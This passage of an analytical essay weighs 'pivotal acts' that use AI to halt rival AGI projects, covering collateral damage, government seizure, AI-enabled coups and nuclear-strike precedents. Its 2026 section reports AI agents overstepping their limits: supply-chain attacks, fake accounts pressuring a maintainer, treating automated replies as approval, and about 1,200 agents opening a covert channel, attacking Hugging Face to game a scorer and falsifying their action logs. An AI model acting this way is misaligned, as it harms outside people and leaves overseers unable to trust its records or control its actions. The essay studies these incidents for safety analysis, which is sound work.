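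This is an argument for keeping a pivotal act narrow. An AI that only disables chips doesn't need to know what people most fear, as one that runs the world for their benefit would. Yudkowsky thought even a narrow AI would be dangerous, because anything powerful enough to save the world was one simple mistake away from destroying it.

Yudkowsky thought an AI was unlikely to cause a hyperexistential catastrophe, an outcome worse than death, because it would have to hit a narrow target. But he thought such outcomes were bad enough to justify avoiding even a tiny probability of one. The possibility of one also weakens the argument that people facing certain extinction have nothing to lose. An attempt with a very small chance of causing one could be worse than no attempt, depending on how small the chance is and how much worse than death one considers the outcome.

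### Partial success

An AI that is aligned but too weak need not do any harm. If it predicts beforehand that the act would fail, it can tell its makers, who can call off the attempt. They lose some time, but other developers become no more hostile. The greater danger is that everybody discovers the act will fail only when it is already under way.

When progress is exponential, destroying even a very large share of the world's AI chips may cause only a short delay. If an act destroyed 90% of them and the remaining stock then doubled every year, the stock would recover in a little over three years. If better algorithms also halved the computing power needed to train a given AI every year, developers could train the same AI again in less than two. These rates are hypothetical, and recovery would take longer if the act also destroyed chip factories.

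The harm also depends on which developers the act misses. If it disables five of six rivals, the sixth takes the lead. The sixth may well be the one that hid its computers best, with no reason to expect it to be the most careful. The other five might have agreed to safety rules before the attack, but afterwards they would probably rebuild in secret and distrust anyone who proposed an inspection.

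A reader of Yudkowsky's 2022 list worried that somebody would take "burn all GPUs" literally and try it with an AI that couldn't do it without catastrophic collateral damage. Many people besides AI developers depend on powerful chips, and businesses use computers to run their supply chains. In a later exchange, another critic expected a sudden act to blindside nearly everybody with influence over the world, and thought the resulting distrust and conflict would probably raise the risk of extinction even if the act delayed dangerous AI.

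People could replace the machines within years, but any deaths would be permanent. Trust might take longer to recover than the delay lasted. The act might also rule out a treaty that had been possible before, so humanity could end up with slightly more time but fewer ways to prevent a catastrophe. A partial success would be better than no attempt only if it gained substantial time and left people able to work together during it.

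### Would the effect last?

In an online discussion, one participant pointed out that people could replace the melted GPUs. Another suggested machines that destroy GPUs, do little else, and are extremely hard to eradicate. The first participant replied that people would find ways around the machines' definition of a GPU, and thought that any real pivotal act would require the AI's team to become an AI-powered world government.

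In Yudkowsky's version, the machines also prevent anybody from building a new system with more than one networked GPU. This would suspend AGI development indefinitely instead of causing "a brief spasmodic costly delay". Readers doubted that the block would hold, because ordinary processors can do much of the same work and people can spread a large calculation over many small computers. Chip designers could also study the machines and try to build hardware that the machines don't recognise.

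One reader described the problem as a curve that runs from destroying no computers, which wouldn't slow AGI, to destroying all of them, which would stop it. Destroying more computers delays AGI longer but does more damage to the economy. A rule that covers only today's AI chips leaves people an obvious way around it, but one broad enough to close every gap would wreck much of modern life.

The same exchange included the partial answer that a team with such an AI could make further moves whenever somebody found a way around the block. Doing one task and then stopping was supposed to make a limited AI safer, but this AI would have to keep watching the world and responding to people trying to outwit it. Its alignment could fail with each new response.

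The effect could last without permanent machines. The fifty uploaded researchers in Yudkowsky's example don't need to stop anyone from making chips, as long as they finish before their rivals do. A limited AI could also help governments enforce a halt they had already agreed to, for instance by improving computer security and chip monitoring. A defender of this idea thought such help could sustain a moratorium for much longer than present methods could. If the effect wore off anyway, the world would still have gained time, and it would have lost less trust because the governments had consented.

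### Would a government seize the AI?

A reader asked Yudkowsky whether a major government would back the team that melted the GPUs. Without that backing, the reader expected the nearest authority to arrest the team, confiscate the AI, and force the team to use it for other purposes.

Yudkowsky answered that machines able to find and melt every GPU could probably melt other things too, or at least credibly threaten to. But he didn't see how anybody would realistically get into that position, even with alignment solved. He expected neither the owners of the big AI laboratories nor their governments to knowingly go along with a deliberate pivotal act. The best he could imagine was that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might form an isolated team or make an emergency pact with Singapore. He called this another problem he didn't know how to solve, though it looked much less impossible to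 him than alignment.

The reader doubted that Singapore would be enough, because larger governments would be very tempted to take the AI, and a small country would face tremendous legal and diplomatic pressure after helping to destroy other people's property. Someone suggested that Singapore would be a less attractive target if it had an ally that could find and melt any object, but wasn't sure how much this would help.

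The threat may protect the team, but it could also provoke other governments. An AI that can only disable chips is a limited tool, at least in principle. If it can also destroy whatever its owners choose, other governments have good reason to treat it as a weapon aimed at them. This supports Christiano's prediction that they would see the laboratory as a threat to their existence. Some of them have nuclear weapons and might act before they knew what the AI was for.

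If a government seizes the AI, the result could easily be worse than if nobody had attempted the act. The AI's makers might have aligned it for only one narrow task. The government would have a powerful system, a reason to hurry, and perhaps nobody willing to explain the system's limits. Other governments would also know that the system exists and who has it. It's hard to see how anybody could reverse the seizure, because the government would have to give up its advantage.

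The reader also worried that people would solve alignment by some miracle and then fail politically because nobody had been working on the politics. A coalition of governments that carried out the act would avoid the arrest, but its members could still quarrel over who controls the AI.

### The winners might keep the power

If the team survives, it has an advantage that nobody else can challenge. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025) examines how a few people with advanced AI could seize a country and keep it. Today, even a dictator relies on soldiers, officials and workers, who might refuse orders. AIs that replaced those people could be loyal to one person, so strikes and civil disobedience would lose much of their force. The ruler wouldn't even need the supporters who helped with the coup.

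Forethought identified three sources of danger. Leaders might openly replace people with AIs that obey only them. They might give AIs secret loyalties, which each generation of AI would build into the next until these AIs were running military equipment. Or they might gain exclusive access to superhuman abilities in areas such as strategy, persuasion and weapons design. A lone team preparing a pivotal act would probably already have such access, because it couldn't overcome its rivals otherwise.

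A coup of this kind might never end, because the rulers could use AIs to preserve their goals far into the future. If it happened in the country with the most advanced AI, the rulers might go on to control the rest of the world. Forethought recommended sharing AI capabilities among several independent groups and designing security that even a company's senior executives can't get around. A company that carried out a pivotal act in secret could do little of this sharing, but several governments acting together could do it.

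Misalignment is still a danger at this stage. Forethought noted that people might stage a coup with AIs that only seem loyal, and hold power until the AIs seized it. A reader of *AI-enabled coups* on LessWrong thought the plotters would make such a takeover very easy, because they have to trust the AI and can't easily use other people to control it. The same would apply to a small team that carried out a pivotal act in secret.

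Permanent rule by a few people could be better than extinction, particularly if the rulers were mild, but it would be a terrible loss if humanity would have survived without the act. Defenders of pivotal acts therefore need to explain how the actors would give up their power.

### Soares's reply

In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), Nate Soares of MIRI agrees that a small group must not decide how the future goes. But he thinks a small group will probably have to act anyway, because there is no competent worldwide collaboration to do it. He proposes that the group end the acute risk period without making any permanent decisions during it. Afterwards, it should pass the question of what to do with the future to some healthier process that leaves room for people to change their minds.

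For example, he argues that it would have been a tragedy if the Romans had been able to fix their morals in place permanently. He sees no reason to think that any modern society has finished learning, or that the people who carry out the act have. But he doesn't consider doing nothing a neutral choice, because AI would then destroy the world and nobody would get to decide.

Soares expected that alignment would probably fail, but he was fairly optimistic about the handover if it succeeded. He thought that without the threat of sudden destruction, people could take as long as they needed. Alignment researchers had already thought about how to hand the decision on, and all the serious ones he knew of wanted to. He also argued that anyone who could solve alignment would have shown a high level of competence and sanity, and would be more likely than most to see why they shouldn't impose their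 own views.

The separation is sensible, but Soares's reasons for expecting people to stick to it are weaker. The researchers he knew might not be in charge when the time came. Company executives or a government could control the AI instead, and they might not share the researchers' ideals. Even a group that made a sincere promise might break it once it had the power to do so. Solving a technical problem also isn't evidence that someone would be willing to give up power.

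One reader who strongly endorsed the essay saw a different problem in it. People who remain free to choose their future could choose torture. The group must either forbid that permanently, which leaves at least one fingerprint on the future, or forbid nothing and accept some risk of terrible suffering to keep the future open.

### Competition inside the winning group

In his 2024 post on shutting down competing AI projects, Thomas Cederborg questioned the assumption that a group that succeeded in doing so could then take its time. In his scenario, which he tried to make as favourable as possible, a group of people has been enhancing its own intelligence, testing each new version of the method on only a quarter of its members in case of side effects. The group builds a limited AI that uploads all its members, protects them from every outside rival and keeps them sane. If a majority votes for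 it, the limited AI will also launch a far more powerful AI that reorganises the world. A majority can also take away a member's vote.

The members plan to spend a long time studying a popular design for this second AI. Then those with the newest enhancement realise that it has changed their values. The others could find out at any moment and remove their votes. These members will lose all influence over the design if they wait, but can still shape it if they persuade the group to launch now, though the design may contain a flaw that nobody has found. They are also the most capable members of the group and probably very persuasive, so the group may hurry even though no competitor remains outside it.

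The same thing could happen among ordinary people. Suppose launching the second AI requires two thirds of the vote in a referendum, and one side has slightly more than that but loses supporters every year. That side would be tempted to launch its preferred design while it still could.

Cederborg thought a flawed design could be far worse than extinction even if the AI carried it out perfectly. His example was Parliamentarian CEV, a version of Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. This version gives extra influence to people who value hurting others for its own sake, and the most to those who want to hurt everybody else as much as possible. Nobody noticed the flaw for years, even though the proposal was fairly prominent. Cederborg also doubted that people who are good at making an AI follow a design would be good at finding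 faults in the design.

Cederborg's first story is elaborate, and he admitted that each added detail makes it less likely. But he meant it as a counterexample to the claim that ending outside competition guarantees enough time, and one plausible counterexample is enough for that. It doesn't show how often a group would hurry. A rule forbidding any launch for a hundred years would remove much of the pressure, if nobody could repeal it. That would be a lasting decision of the kind Soares wanted to postpone, though much milder than choosing the whole future. Cederborg himself proposed that people start looking for flaws in such designs now, before anybody has a reason to rush.

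### The conditions affect one another

The 26% figure comes from treating the six conditions as independent, which they clearly aren't. If one underlying cause made them all hold or fail together, the chance of success would be 80%. If they conflicted badly enough, it could be zero, even though each condition still had an 80% chance on its own.

Meeting some of these conditions makes others more likely. An aligned and capable AI could warn its makers that a rival would escape, or predict how governments would respond. If the AI had an 80% chance of being aligned, and each of the other five conditions had a 95% chance of being met once it was, the attempt would succeed about 62% of the time.

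Other conditions conflict with each other. Surviving without allies may require an AI that can threaten governments, which is harder to align than one that only disables chips. Consulting governments beforehand would make arrest less likely, but rivals might find out. Keeping the block in place for decades requires somebody to keep the power to enforce it, which makes permanent rule more likely.

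Safety restrictions create another conflict, because they can make an AI more likely to be aligned but less capable. If limiting the AI raises the chance of alignment from 80% to 95% but cuts the chance that it is capable enough from 80% to 50%, and the other four conditions stay at 80%, the attempt succeeds only 19% of the time. But the chance of an alignment failure falls from 20% to 5%, and most of the added failures come from an AI that is too weak. If its makers can discover the weakness before they act, the restricted AI could be the better choice even though it is less likely to end the acute risk period.

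## What does the record suggest about how attempts go wrong?

Nobody has attempted a pivotal act, but there is indirect evidence on two parts of the problem. During 2026, government testers and AI companies learned a good deal about whether AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, do only what their operators ask. Since 1981, several governments have attacked other countries' nuclear programmes, which is probably the closest precedent for stopping a rival's AI project by force.

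### Do AI agents keep to their task?

On 28 July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine test of hacking ability. AISI had run one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. In the worst case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted a malicious change to a stranger's software project, then created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. This is a supply-chain attack, which corrupts software that other people will install.

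AISI's researchers then built a simulation to measure how often models do this. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's models on 100 invented scenarios, generally five times each. A scenario typically gave the model a system to break into, a summary of earlier attempts that had all failed, and internet access that somebody seemed to have left on by accident. Other AI models made up the responses, so nothing real was at risk. The researchers also switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking.

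A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra tried to plant malicious code in an outside project in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. These figures may be too low, because some runs reached their time limit while the agent was still trying to set up a fake identity.

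Clearer instructions helped a great deal. Souly and colleagues added the line "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to the ten scenarios that had most often led to attacks by Astra, and full attacks fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49. But a failure rate of 8% would still be alarming in an AI that could disable the world's chips. Operators of a pivotal act would also find it much harder to say what is in scope, because the AI would be acting in the whole world rather than on two small networks.

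In those ten scenarios, Astra requested permission for a specific action in 82% of runs, and each time it received an automatic message to proceed using its best judgement. It treated this as approval in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that no human had written the message. An AI that asks permission is probably safer than one that doesn't, provided somebody is there to answer, but nobody might be available during a fast, worldwide operation.

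The main reason to doubt these results is that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation. If it attacked because it thought nobody could get hurt, the test exaggerates the danger. But Astra also attacked targets it had described as probably real, and some of its evidence for a simulation was wrong. In one case it decided a string was fake because it thought the string had 63 characters, when it had 64.

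### Eight models on the same test

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues later ran the simulation on eight models from the two companies for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026). When an agent didn't attack, they read its reasoning to see why it had stopped.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
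| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

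The last column matters for a pivotal act. GPT-5.5 scored perfectly, but mostly because it expected an attack to be too difficult, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might attack. This is a small, measurable version of Yudkowsky's worry about AIs that behave well only while they are weak.

Opus 5.5 looks much better, and its stated reasons are the right ones. Anthropic rates the model's misalignment risk as "low" in its system card, the safety document it publishes with a new model. But the newer Anthropic models were also far more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore couldn't tell whether the newer models had become safer or better at recognising a test. A developer preparing for a first critical try would face the same uncertainty, with much more at stake.

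They also returned to the original incident, in which Mythos 5 had claimed that the maintainer was a simulated character. They rewrote the model's notes with more and more evidence that he was a real person with no connection to the test, then let it continue in a simulation. With 16 additions, it went on attacking in every run they observed. When they stopped and asked it directly, it usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Even after they added a section ordering it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

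The model's answers were mostly correct, but they didn't predict what it would do. This is a problem for any plan in which operators question an AI before letting it act. The researchers suspect a kind of motivated reasoning, since every clearly invalid argument they found supported continuing the task. They think training that rewards finishing tasks may be responsible, though they had little information about how Anthropic trained the model.

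### The Hugging Face attack

In the largest incident of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents spent several days in July hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another nonprofit, then spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report, but the three investigators said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

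OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a hacking benchmark and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of the agents managed to communicate, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and wanted to trick the automated scorer into passing them anyway. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

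The agents were surprisingly organised. One sent out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients passed work on to others. Some agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the rest. Their arrangements sometimes broke down in conflict, but over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main attack quickly joined it. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents realised the attack was out of scope and unethical, but took part because they thought the research would be useful and were generally inclined to help their peers.

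Carlsmith's idea is to deny AIs a private channel. OpenAI intended to do this with these agents, but they found one within hours. The agents also researched ways to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained small falsifications. As far as the investigators could see, the agents were trying to fool the scorer, not the humans. But people supervising a pivotal act would rely on the same kind of records.

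### The companies' evidence and OpenAI's shelved model

Other evidence suggests that agents usually behave. OpenAI says that Astra is better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. After Anthropic discovered that its own models had broken into real systems during tests, it had Claude, its AI model, review 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access. The review found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

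These results are consistent with AISI's. Most of what people ask of an agent is routine work that it can do honestly. AISI chose hard problems on which every honest attempt had failed, and the Hugging Face agents had tasks that nobody could complete honestly. A model can improve on routine work while getting worse on tasks like these. A pivotal act would resemble the hard tasks, because it would be long and difficult, and opponents would be trying to prevent it.

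OpenAI planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026 but did not. Reuters, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, said in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* linked the decision to doubts about whether safeguards would be enough for future models. This shows that a leading company will hold back a valuable product over the same fault that would make a pivotal act dangerous. But the pause was short. By early December, GPT-6.2 Astra had been on the market for two weeks, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*. OpenAI said it had released the model with stricter safeguards against dangerous hacking.

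Meanwhile, the models have become much better at hacking. AISI built a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of it in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. The newer model's typical run took about 15 hours and cost $168. The network had no human defenders, and a mistake in its setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Even so, an AI able to sabotage some of a rival's computers seems much closer than it did in 2022, though one that will sabotage only those computers seems less close.

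These agents went too far in order to finish a task or get a passing score, and none appears to have wanted power for its own sake. In a pivotal act, an AI like this might shut down hospitals along with data centres because that was the surest way to disable every chip. The 2026 incidents are much weaker evidence about whether an AI would use the act to take over the world.

### What did bombing Osirak achieve?

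On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Israel wanted to stop Iraq from using it to make plutonium for a bomb. The raid destroyed the reactor and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician.

The raid's effect on Iraq's nuclear ambitions is harder to judge. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used new Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) and found that Iraq had no dedicated weapons programme in 1981 and was at most drifting towards one. The reactor was also poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and both inspectors and French technicians would have been watching it. After the raid, Saddam Hussein committed himself to a secret programme with far more money and staff. Iraq had to enrich uranium instead, which was slower and harder, and the programme was badly run. Still,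 by 1991 Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

Estimates of the delay differ because they depend on what Iraq would have done without the raid. If Saddam would have pursued a bomb anyway, Israel arguably forced him onto a worse route to one. If he might have remained undecided for years, the raid probably brought an Iraqi bomb closer. The raid's planners couldn't know which was true, and historians with access to Iraqi sources still disagree.

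The secret programme ended because Iraq invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed. Bombing did only part of the work of ending it. When the air campaign began in January 1991, the American target list contained two nuclear sites, but inspectors who entered Iraq after the war eventually found more than twenty. The United States had been watching Iraq closely and had weeks to bomb it with the world's most powerful air force, but it didn't know where most of the programme was. Inspectors were able to finish the work because Iraq had been defeated.

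Other cases are more favourable to strikes. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria had been building in secret at al-Kibar. Syria denied the reactor had existed, didn't retaliate, and is not known to have rebuilt it. Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann compared attacks on nuclear facilities since the Second World War in *Attacking the Atom* (2011) and found that some did set the target's programme back. Osirak is therefore a poor basis for a general rule that strikes backfire. But Syria's programme seems to have depended on one building and on help from North Korea, so it had little left to rebuild with, whereas leading AI developers have many data centres and thousands of experts.

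### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment site. Researchers identified it in 2010. Most experts believe the United States and Israel made it, though neither government has admitted this. Stuxnet is the closest historical case to an AI quietly sabotaging a rival's machines, because it made centrifuges spin at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings.

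The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that the worm destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, roughly a tenth of those at Natanz. American officials privately claimed it had delayed Iran by eighteen months or more. Independent researchers have mostly judged its effect to be smaller. Iran replaced the broken machines within months and was soon enriching more uranium than before. Ivanka Barzashka argued in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) that any setback was small and that the attack may even have helped Iran by showing it where it was vulnerable.

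Stuxnet also escaped, infecting around 100,000 computers, many of them outside Iran. It was built to do damage only where it found the right equipment, which prevented most collateral damage. But it provoked Iran to respond in kind. Iran built up its own hacking forces, and American officials later blamed it for attacks on American banks and the Saudi state oil company.

One critic of pivotal acts used Stuxnet to argue that sabotage on the necessary scale isn't feasible. Two capable states appear to have spent years on one worm for one known site, and most of the centrifuges survived. Someone trying to stop every AI project would face many kinds of hardware and software, networks not connected to the internet, and spare computers in storage. Centrifuges are also unusually easy to wreck because they spin so fast, whereas most attacks on a computer leave the chips usable.

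### The 2025 strikes on Iran

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025 and killed several of its leading nuclear scientists. On 22 June the United States joined in and hit the enrichment plant at Natanz, another buried inside a mountain at Fordow, and a nuclear complex at Isfahan. Both governments said they were preventing Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. The strikes severely damaged all three sites, and Iranian authorities said the war killed more than a thousand people.

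Estimates of the delay varied widely. President Trump said the sites had been "obliterated". A preliminary assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency, leaked within days, put the setback at a few months. In early July a Pentagon spokesman put it at one to two years. The disagreement suggests that even the people who carry out a pivotal act may not know afterwards whether it worked.

Much of the uncertainty concerned material that Iran may have moved or buried. Before the strikes, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Afterwards, international inspectors no longer knew where it was. Iran suspended cooperation with them in July, so the attack also left outsiders much less able to monitor the programme. Any attack on AI projects would carry the same risk of making them harder to monitor.

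### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

For four years the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and some people urged it to use force to stop others from getting them. General Leslie Groves, who had run the project that built the bomb, wrote in 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the West to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. The American government proposed such control in 1946, and the Soviet Union rejected the terms, but the United States did not attack.

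The lead was shorter than most officials expected. In 1949, American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most likely get a bomb in mid-1953. The Soviets tested one in August 1949, with help from spies inside the American project. This fits Yudkowsky's view that rivals catch up within a few years, and suggests that a leader may badly overestimate how much time it has.

An attack might not have prevented the Soviet test. In 1949 a committee of American officers led by Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but would not by itself force a surrender. The United States would then have had to invade an enormous country or keep bombing it for years. So the first country to hold a decisive weapon may not have been able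 to stop its main rival by any means its leaders would accept.

Restraint worked tolerably well, in that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But eight more countries built nuclear weapons, and the world came close to nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. We can't tell from one history how likely that war was. People who think the world narrowly escaped disaster will draw a different lesson than people who think deterrence made war between the great powers very unlikely.

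### Where the comparison breaks down

Human attackers often failed because they didn't know where to strike or couldn't reach what they found. A far more capable AI might locate every hidden data centre, disable them all within an hour and notice any attempt to rebuild. The nuclear record shows how hard this is for people, but it is weak evidence about what such an AI could do. The critic who brought up Stuxnet replied that intelligence wouldn't remove practical delays. Design is a small part of engineering, and even an existing chip factory needs about 14 to 24 weeks to turn raw materials into finished chips. If the act depended on machines that nobody had built before, rivals and governments might notice the preparations.

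AI projects also differ from nuclear programmes as targets. A large data centre uses as much electricity as a city and is hard to hide, which should help an attacker. But a trained model is a computer file that people can copy to another country in hours, which Iran couldn't do with its centrifuges. An attack might destroy nearly all the hardware and still leave a copy of the model, the most dangerous part, intact.

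Part of what went wrong after Osirak might not happen with AI. The raid made Iraq determined to pursue a nuclear programme it had been hesitant about, whereas the leading AI companies are already spending enormous sums with little hesitation. But most governments don't yet have a secret military project to build the most powerful AI possible, and an attack on their companies' data centres could persuade them to start one.

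The biggest difference is that a nuclear programme doesn't itself threaten extinction if it survives an attack, so delaying it by two years can be worthwhile. The delay leaves time for sanctions, negotiations, a change of government or another strike. If any surviving AI project could kill everyone, an attack that missed one would only postpone the disaster unless people used the delay to prevent it.

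The same difference weakens the case for copying America's restraint. American leaders could tolerate a Soviet bomb because they could threaten to retaliate, and the Soviet leaders wanted to survive. A threat of retaliation might also restrain a government that was considering building a dangerous AI, if the government believed the AI was dangerous. It would not stop a developer that wrongly thought its AI was safe.

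## Does planning a pivotal act cause harm by itself?

Critch thinks a plan for a pivotal act can do harm years before anyone carries it out. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), he imagines an institution that intends to use AGI to shut down every other AGI project by force. Force here includes methods that need not injure anyone, such as hacking competitors and destroying their data, sending tiny robots to break their chips, and running AI-written media campaigns to turn the law against them. It also includes demonstrating such powers and telling competitors to stop "or else".

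The trouble starts with hiring, because the staff have to be willing to treat the rest of the world as an opponent. Critch expects them to distrust neighbouring institutions, which will then not want to work with them. As the team grows, its members no longer all know each other, and some leave for other laboratories. Those who remain may suspect that a new colleague who questions the plan will betray it. If the team eventually gets a powerful AI, its members will feel they must make a difference before competitors can stop them or defend themselves. Critch thinks this pressure could lead them to do something rash that makes extinction more likely.

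The plan also affects rivals, who will probably hear of it from employees who change jobs. A laboratory that expects another to destroy its hardware has a strong reason to build AGI first. Its staff may also fear for their own safety, since an attack on machines could accidentally hurt people nearby. Critch expects frightened developers to take more risks, so a plan meant to end the race could speed it up.

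These are predictions, and Critch doesn't name an organisation that went wrong in this way. Armies and intelligence agencies run secret, hostile projects with thousands of staff, so an institution with similar discipline may be able to manage internal distrust. The effect on rivals depends on how hard they would race anyway. Critch wrote that none of the successful AI laboratories he talked to accepted the case for forcible shutdown, so if one had been found to accept it, its relations with the others could have suffered badly. Companies that already race as fast as they can have less room to speed up, but they could still cut back on safety.

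### Who should hold the off switch?

Critch accepts much of the reasoning behind pivotal acts, including the claim that one safe AGI wouldn't protect humanity if the world let every other project continue. But he rejects the conclusion that the first group to build a safe AGI should attack the other projects.

He wants humanity to develop ways of destroying hardware in an emergency, such as an AGI that has leaked onto the internet or a country that is building one unsafely. His example is a non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse device that people could deploy quickly to disable electronics over a wide area. This would do much less incidental damage than bombs. But he doesn't want AGI developers to be the ones planning to build such weapons. Invading other people's property is already frightening, and it is more so if an AGI that might be deceiving its makers designs or carries out the attack.

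The distinction is useful, but acting on it requires another institution that is ready to hold the weapons. When Critch later suggested a worldwide network of pulse emitters, Yudkowsky asked who would run it, how they would monitor every computer, and what they would do to countries that refused. He said he had used "burn all GPUs" to be frank that such measures are scary, whereas a vague plan can sound milder than it is. A public body would be accountable for the weapons, but using them would still destroy property in countries that hadn't agreed to it.

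### Would a taboo help?

Critch wanted people to stop joking about pivotal acts. At gatherings of people interested in effective altruism and rationality, he had heard guests say that some laboratory should melt all the chip factories as soon as it had AGI, and then explain that they didn't mean it. At least a dozen others did mean it, and an outsider who overheard such remarks couldn't easily tell who was joking.

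One defender of pivotal acts welcomed discussion of gradual alternatives but objected to treating the subject as villainous. Even somebody who thinks humanity probably won't need a pivotal act might see a 10% chance that it will. If it does, a stigma would leave people without a plan, and the defender thought a team that rushed into an act at the last minute would be much more likely to cause a disaster than one that could draw on decades of debate. The stigma already does harm, because Yudkowsky won't name the act he favours and so nobody can look for flaws in it.

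How much a taboo on discussing pivotal acts helps or harms depends on what the discussion would achieve. Suppose a taboo raises the chance of survival by one percentage point if humanity doesn't need a pivotal act, and lowers it by twenty points if it does. With a 10% chance of needing one, the taboo lowers the overall chance of survival by 1.1 points (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1). If discussion would improve the chance of survival by only five points in the case where humanity needs an act, the taboo raises the overall chance by 0.4 points instead. Nobody knows the real numbers, but the case against a taboo is strong only if discussing an act beforehand makes it much safer.

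A critic in the same exchange replied that the pressure on LessWrong instead favors pivotal acts, because many people there take them for granted and tend to dismiss gentler proposals as unworkable. The defender proposed that each side encourage people to take the other's approach seriously while saying openly how unlikely it thought that approach was to work.

Most of Critch's argument concerns laboratories that intend to act, not people who study the question. Researchers who have no AGI and no plan to get one can publish work on what a shutdown would require. That work would give a later decision-maker much of the preparation the defender wants, and it would probably frighten rivals less than a laboratory's own plan would. But if the same researchers also advise a laboratory, a rival may not distinguish their work from the laboratory's plan.

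### Can demonstrations persuade governments?

Critch's readers also doubted that anyone else would do the job. One wrote that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan, because most people who consider pivotal acts picture a world where the United Nations doesn't care about the danger and nobody can make it care. This reader thought such people disagreed with Critch because they expected less from institutions, not because they reasoned badly. But the reader shared Critch's dislike of calls for unilateral action, and thought that urging it on laboratories one has no influence over might do harm and achieve nothing.

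Critch answers that a company will probably develop other surprising abilities before it reaches AGI. It can show these to influential, neutral outsiders who hadn't believed such things were possible, and they can then help bring in regulation. Another reader compared this to COVID. A shock can change officials' priorities, even though it doesn't make them cleverer. Somebody who had already met the American drug regulators, built vaccine factories and designed emergency trials would have got approval much more easily when the pandemic came. If this is right, a demonstration does the most good when somebody has a detailed proposal ready.

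There were plenty of demonstrations in 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and the British government's institute measured how often models would attack outsiders. But in September, President Trump said that a smart president was all it would take to rein in AI, according to a New York Times report that *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites. The paper also quotes him as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" His remarks count against Critch's answer, since so many of the leading developers are American. They don't refute it, because two months is a short time in politics and later demonstrations may be harder to ignore. Rendall and colleagues also think that China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, which leaves some room for persuasion.

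### The same problem between states

Governments could frighten each other just as laboratories do. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that no great power would let a rival build a superintelligence unopposed. The rival could use it to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and endanger everyone, so other states would have good reason to sabotage the project before it was finished.

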